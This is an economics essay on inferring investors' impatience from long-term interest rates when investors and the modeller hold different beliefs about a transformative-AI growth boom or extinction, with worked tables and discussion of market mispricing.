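Suppose a woman carries an umbrella because she heard a forecast of rain, but the day stays dry. To infer how much she dislikes getting wet, her neighbour needs to know what forecast she heard. If he assumes she knew it would stay dry, he will wrongly conclude that she likes carrying an umbrella.

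Interest rates depend on how much investors choose to lend, and only the investors' own expectations about AI can affect that choice. A modeller who replaces those expectations with more accurate ones when inferring investors' patience from interest rates will get the wrong answer.

Once the modeller has ρ and γ, she needs her own best estimate of AI's effects to work out what society should do. In the numerical example, the tolerated risk of 7.9% assumes that AI is certain to raise growth to 10% if humanity survives. Suppose she thinks adoption has a 20% chance of doing that and otherwise leaves growth unchanged. Average wellbeing with AI is then 0.2 × 7.82 + 0.8 × 7.20 = 7.32, and the tolerated risk falls to 1 − 7.20/7.32, or 1.7%. If she instead used the beliefs of investors who expect AI to leave growth unchanged, the tolerated risk would be zero, however strong her own evidence for a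 boom.

The rule conflicts with rational expectations, the usual assumption in economics that people in a model believe the probabilities the model uses. Under that assumption, a single probability serves both purposes. This stops modellers from inventing a mistaken belief to explain every price that doesn't fit the model, but it also presumes that investors are right about AI, which this modeller doubts. Solving for the parameters inside the model makes it especially easy to use one probability for both purposes without noticing.

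### Four combinations of beliefs

The next table shows the results when the modeller breaks the rule by putting her own belief into the fit. Investors and the modeller each put the chance of an immediate boom at either zero or 20%. The true ρ is 0.5% in every case, and the tolerated risk is again calculated for a boom that is certain if humanity survives.

| Investors' chance of a boom | Modeller's chance | 30-year rate | ρ fitted with the modeller's belief | Tolerated risk |
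|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.75% | 0.5% | 7.9% |
| 0% | 20% | 2.75% | −0.23% | No finite answer |
| 20% | 0% | 3.48% | 1.23% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 3.48% | 0.5% | 7.9% |

With investors' beliefs in the fit, ρ would be 0.5% in every row.

If investors ignore AI, the calibration is not circular. The interest rate has no AI component, so the ordinary fit gives the right answer even if the modeller is convinced that a boom is likely. The error returns if she tries to make the calibration consistent with her own forecast by subtracting 0.73 points for a belief that investors never had. She then gets ρ = 2.75% − 2.25% − 0.73% = −0.23%, which means that people care more about their future wellbeing than their present wellbeing. Only that preference could explain why people who saw a good chance of becoming rich would lend at such a low rate. If she instead holds ρ at 0.5% and solves for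 γ inside the model, she gets 1.04 and a tolerated risk of 48%.

A sceptic makes the opposite mistake. If investors see a 20% chance of an AI boom and she sees none, she leaves AI out of her model and has no obvious reason to consider it when fitting ρ, so she gets 1.23%. If she then uses that value to work out how much risk would be worth taking for AI that could deliver 10% growth, her answer of 11.1% is too high. People who think AI is overhyped therefore also need to correct for investors' expectations about it.

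If a modeller follows the rule, her finished model won't reproduce the market rate. With ρ at 0.5% and her own 20% chance of a boom, it gives 3.48%, while the market rate is 2.75%. The gap of 0.73 points comes from her disagreement with investors, not from a calibration error, and it disappears if she puts their beliefs back in.

In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate on 31 March 2026 as 2.75%, the same as the example's rate without AI. With γ at 1.5 and ordinary growth at 1.5%, that rate implies a ρ of 0.5% if investors were ignoring AI and −0.23% if they saw a 20% chance of a boom. The modeller needs a view on how well markets price AI to choose between these values.

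### Why a wrong price might last

At a rate of 2.75%, a bond that pays £1 in 30 years costs 44p. To an investor who sees a 20% chance of a boom, it is worth 35p. If other investors came to agree with her, the price would fall by a fifth. She could profit from that fall by selling the bond short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. People usually trust prices because investors keep making such trades until the mispricing is gone.

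Short selling is a poor way to bet on extinction. The seller normally has to leave the proceeds with her broker as security, so she has nothing extra to spend until the price falls. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI killed everyone overnight, the price might never fall. They reply that this requires both a very sudden catastrophe and investors who fail to anticipate it.

They also describe borrowing money and spending it, a bet that works even if the market never corrects itself. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and can borrow $10 at 0%. She expects to repay $5 on average, and borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

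At less extreme odds, the cost of borrowing cancels out the advantage. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years lowers the expected repayment on a 30-year loan by a fifth, equivalent to cutting the yearly rate by 0.74 percentage points. Few households can borrow for 30 years at a rate within 0.74 points of the government's. People who already own bonds can hold fewer of them instead of borrowing, so most of the pressure on prices would have to come from them.

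Bets that take years to pay off are also expensive to hold. In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, Halperin compares them to election betting. Four years before an American presidential election, the odds often imply that hopeless candidates have a real chance, because anyone who bets against them has to tie up money until the vote. Similarly, if bond prices took ten years to correct, a 20% gain would come to about 2% a year. And if the 30-year yield fell by one percentage point before it rose, the bond's price would jump by about 35%, and a short seller who couldn't post more collateral would have to close the position at a loss.

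Investors may also have given AI little thought. Halperin says that very few people in finance were thinking about transformative AI two or three years before the interview. By 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner was running a fund based on ideas about transformative AI, but its roughly $1.5 billion was less than a ten-thousandth of the $17 trillion of privately held Treasuries that Chow and colleagues counted a few years earlier. Halperin had also seen figures suggesting that banks and consultancies had, on average, hardly changed their ten-year growth forecasts, although a few forecasters were far more optimistic.

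### Why investors may be right

The main counterargument is how much money investors could make by betting correctly. Chow and colleagues estimated the effect of a three-point rise in long-term real rates. Treasuries lose about 4% of their value for each point, so the total loss would be 12% of $17 trillion, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds maturing in more than ten years, which gives the rounded figure of $1 trillion in potential profit.

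A three-point error should attract a lot of attention, but a smaller one might not. For the example's mispricing of 0.73 points, the same calculation gives about $270 billion. That sum is spread over the whole market, though, and a single trader cares more about the return on her own position, which may be only 2% a year. The argument from size is therefore good evidence against gross mispricing but weaker evidence against an error of 0.73 points.

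Markets have also priced in information before it became public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices seem to have pointed to the responsible company before any definitive information came out. When the United States tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, the shares of lithium producers rose by 461%, while those of companies producing radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian inferred that the bomb used lithium and circulated a paper about it at RAND, the defence research organisation where he worked, until his superiors suppressed it.

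These stories show that prices can reflect facts that somebody already knows. Halperin mentions research on coups organised by the CIA during the Cold War, which found that shares in companies that stood to gain rose beforehand, apparently because insiders traded on leaks. A secret breakthrough in an AI lab might leak in the same way. But nobody knows what AI will do to the economy over 30 years, so that information can't leak. Halperin finds market prices most convincing as evidence against very early dates for transformative AI, since a wrong price is easier to exploit when the bet pays off soon.

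Investor inattention is a weaker explanation for mispricing than it used to be. In February 2026, an essay by the firm Citrini described a hypothetical 2028 economy in which AI had replaced office workers and spending had collapsed. The essay went viral, and some people blamed it for a fall in share prices. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the episode showed how far ahead investors look, though he doubted that the essay's economics were coherent. If prices did fall because of a faulty argument, investors were paying attention to AI but not necessarily judging it well.

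Andrews and Farboodi conclude from market movements around model releases that investors as a group take transformative AI seriously. If they are right, the assumption that investors give it a probability of exactly 0% is only a convenient simplification.

Economists can't settle whether the current rate is right by testing it. Chow and colleagues recall the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of whether a price is correct also tests the theory of what the price should be. Here the theory is the pricing equation, so anyone who calls 2.75% too low has already chosen values for ρ and γ. An ordinary-looking rate also doesn't prove that investors have overlooked AI, because in the model of unequal households described on Marginal Revolution, investors who fully expect a boom still accept low yields.

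I would not assume that markets either ignore AI completely or price it correctly. Investors are probably too well informed to overlook it, but the obstacles to long-term bets could leave interest rates off by half a percentage point or more.

### What forecasters expect, compared with investors

In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues calculated how far the 30-year real rate would rise if investors agreed with various forecasts. Transformative AI again means 30% growth or extinction. They assumed a 15% chance of extinction if such AI arrives, and set γ to 1.

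| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year rate, in points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043, close to Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Under Cotra's dates, raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% increases the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Adding a 20% chance that the economy stagnates by 2053 has a larger effect, reducing the rise in the rate from 3.1 percentage points to 2.1.

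An AI component of one percentage point, the top of the range consistent with recent yields, implies a chance of transformative AI within 20 years of a little under 20%. Investors therefore seem to think it much less likely than Cotra did in 2022, and the gap has probably widened since. According to the summary in the 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. On Metaculus, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 has stayed above 95% since 2023.

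Most forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, but a bond's price depends on how much people will consume. Suppose investors were 95% sure of human-level AI by 2040 but saw only a 20% chance that it would lift growth to 10%. They would then put the chance of a boom starting around 2040 at 19%. With γ at 1.5, this adds about 0.6 percentage points to a 30-year rate in 2026, which is within the plausible range. Investors may therefore agree with the forecasters about the technology but disagree about its effect on growth.

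Forecasts of catastrophe need the same care. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Chow and colleagues (2023) cite, the median date for AI outperforming people at every task was about 2059. Among those who answered a further question, the median chance that such AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10%. Together, these suggest roughly a 5% chance of such an outcome by 2059, which would add about 0.16 percentage points to a long-term interest rate. Even that may overstate the effect, because people who lose power but survive might still need their savings.

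Economists tend to expect less from AI than AI researchers do. In another survey the paper cites, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070. Bond investors may well take their growth forecasts from economists.

A modeller should also check that her own AI forecast isn't already based on interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites low real rates as evidence, including a one-year rate of 1.2% in May 2023. The paper's 30-year rate of 1.6% is more relevant to a boom that may be 20 years away. But if a modeller lowered her probability of transformative AI because of that rate, and then used the probability to estimate how much of the rate is due to AI, she would be using the same evidence twice.

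### When investors disagree

So far, all investors have held the same belief. Suppose instead that half of all wealth belongs to people who see a 20% chance of an immediate boom, and half to people who see no chance of one. If both groups trade freely, the market behaves roughly as if everyone saw a 10% chance, which raises the 30-year rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 3.09%. Nobody holds the belief this rate implies, since the first group thinks the rate should be 3.48% and the second thinks it should be 2.75%.

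The modeller can still recover ρ by subtracting 0.34 points, but a survey may not give her that figure. If the believers are rich and make up only a tenth of the population, the average estimate of the chance of a boom is 2%. Using that average, she would subtract 0.07 points and get a ρ of about 0.8%. Halperin adds in the Future of Life Institute interview that willingness to take risks matters as well as wealth, and that the opinion that counts is held by the person on the verge of buying or selling.

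If believers own AI stocks and those stocks rise, believers gain a larger share of all wealth and more influence on the bond market. The AI component of interest rates can then grow without anyone changing their mind.

Sometimes one group's beliefs have no effect on the interest rate. In a type of model that Chow and colleagues review, nobody can borrow, and the rate depends on whoever most wants to save. Sceptics in the example want to save more than believers because they don't expect to become rich. The rate would therefore be 2.75%, the same as if there were no believers. A modeller who subtracted 0.34 points for the average belief would get a ρ of 0.16%.

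Even people with similar forecasts may respond in opposite ways. Halperin says that his colleague Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI, has talked about putting less money into his children's college savings. Some people in San Francisco are saving more because they are uncertain about the future and may lose their jobs. A single probability of transformative AI can't explain both responses, so the modeller also needs to know what each group expects to happen to its own income.

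### Overpricing and later corrections

The same rule applies if investors are too optimistic about AI. A modeller who thinks the 20% chance investors give to a boom is far too high should still subtract 0.73 points, because investors' optimism raised the rate by that amount. Likewise, a calibration to the American productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s should use the growth investors expected at the time, not the growth that followed. Klein notes that productivity growth later returned to its old pace, but investors who bought bonds during the boom couldn't know when it would end.

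However, overpricing can change the economy itself. In Caballero's model, the capital that companies build during an overoptimistic boom can outlast the optimism and leave workers with higher wages. A modeller who thinks investors are wrong therefore can't assume that the economy will return to normal once they realise it, and their mistake may affect her own growth forecast.

In the opposite case, the market ignores AI at first and prices it in later. Suppose the modeller fits ρ at 0.5% when the rate is 2.75%. A year later, investors assign a 20% chance to a boom, and the rate rises to 3.48%. Her original value is still right, because nobody has become less patient. But if she refits ρ every year assuming ordinary growth, she will now get the sceptic's 1.23%. She would do better to keep the old value or include investors' new belief in the fit.

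Such a correction would even be useful if nothing else affected rates, because the change in the rate would show how much investors' beliefs had changed. But other things do affect rates, and Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation. Anyone who followed Chow and colleagues' suggestion to bet on higher rates has probably made money, but that doesn't prove that investors have come to believe in AI.

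A correction can also affect prices before it happens. Suppose investors see no chance of a boom, but think there is an even chance that next year other investors will put the probability at 20%. Today's bond price would fall to about halfway between 44p and 35p, and the 30-year rate would rise to about 3.1%. If the modeller asked these investors about AI, they would say they expected nothing from it, so she would subtract nothing and get a ρ of 0.85%. Prices therefore depend partly on what investors expect one another to believe.

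### Whether mistaken choices reveal preferences

The rule assumes that people reveal their preferences even when they act on false beliefs. In support of this assumption, someone who takes an umbrella because of a wrong forecast dislikes getting wet as much as if the forecast had been right. Similarly, investors who wrongly dismiss AI still trade the present against the future they expect, and their impatience affects that trade in the usual way. If they later regret having saved so much, they will have changed their minds about AI, not about how much the future matters to them.

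However, many people leave their pension contributions at whatever level their employer chose. They have never considered whether AI will change their lives, which is different from judging that the chance is 0%, and they may never have compared the interest rate with their own impatience either. A value of ρ fitted to their behaviour may therefore partly measure habit rather than impatience.

This objection applies to any calibration based on saving, whether or not the model includes AI. It is strongest for households and weaker for professional bond investors, who do compare returns. It also doesn't support calibrating the model with the modeller's own beliefs, since people who have never thought about AI didn't act on her forecast.

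A more serious limitation is that bond prices provide little evidence about the γ that applies to a twentyfold rise in consumption. People who bought bonds expecting 1.5% growth weren't deciding how much such a rise would be worth to them, and the usual formula assumes that the γ behind their ordinary choices still applies. Investors who see a 20% chance of a boom provide hardly any more evidence, because that belief raises the 30-year rate by nearly the same amount whether their γ is 1 or 3.
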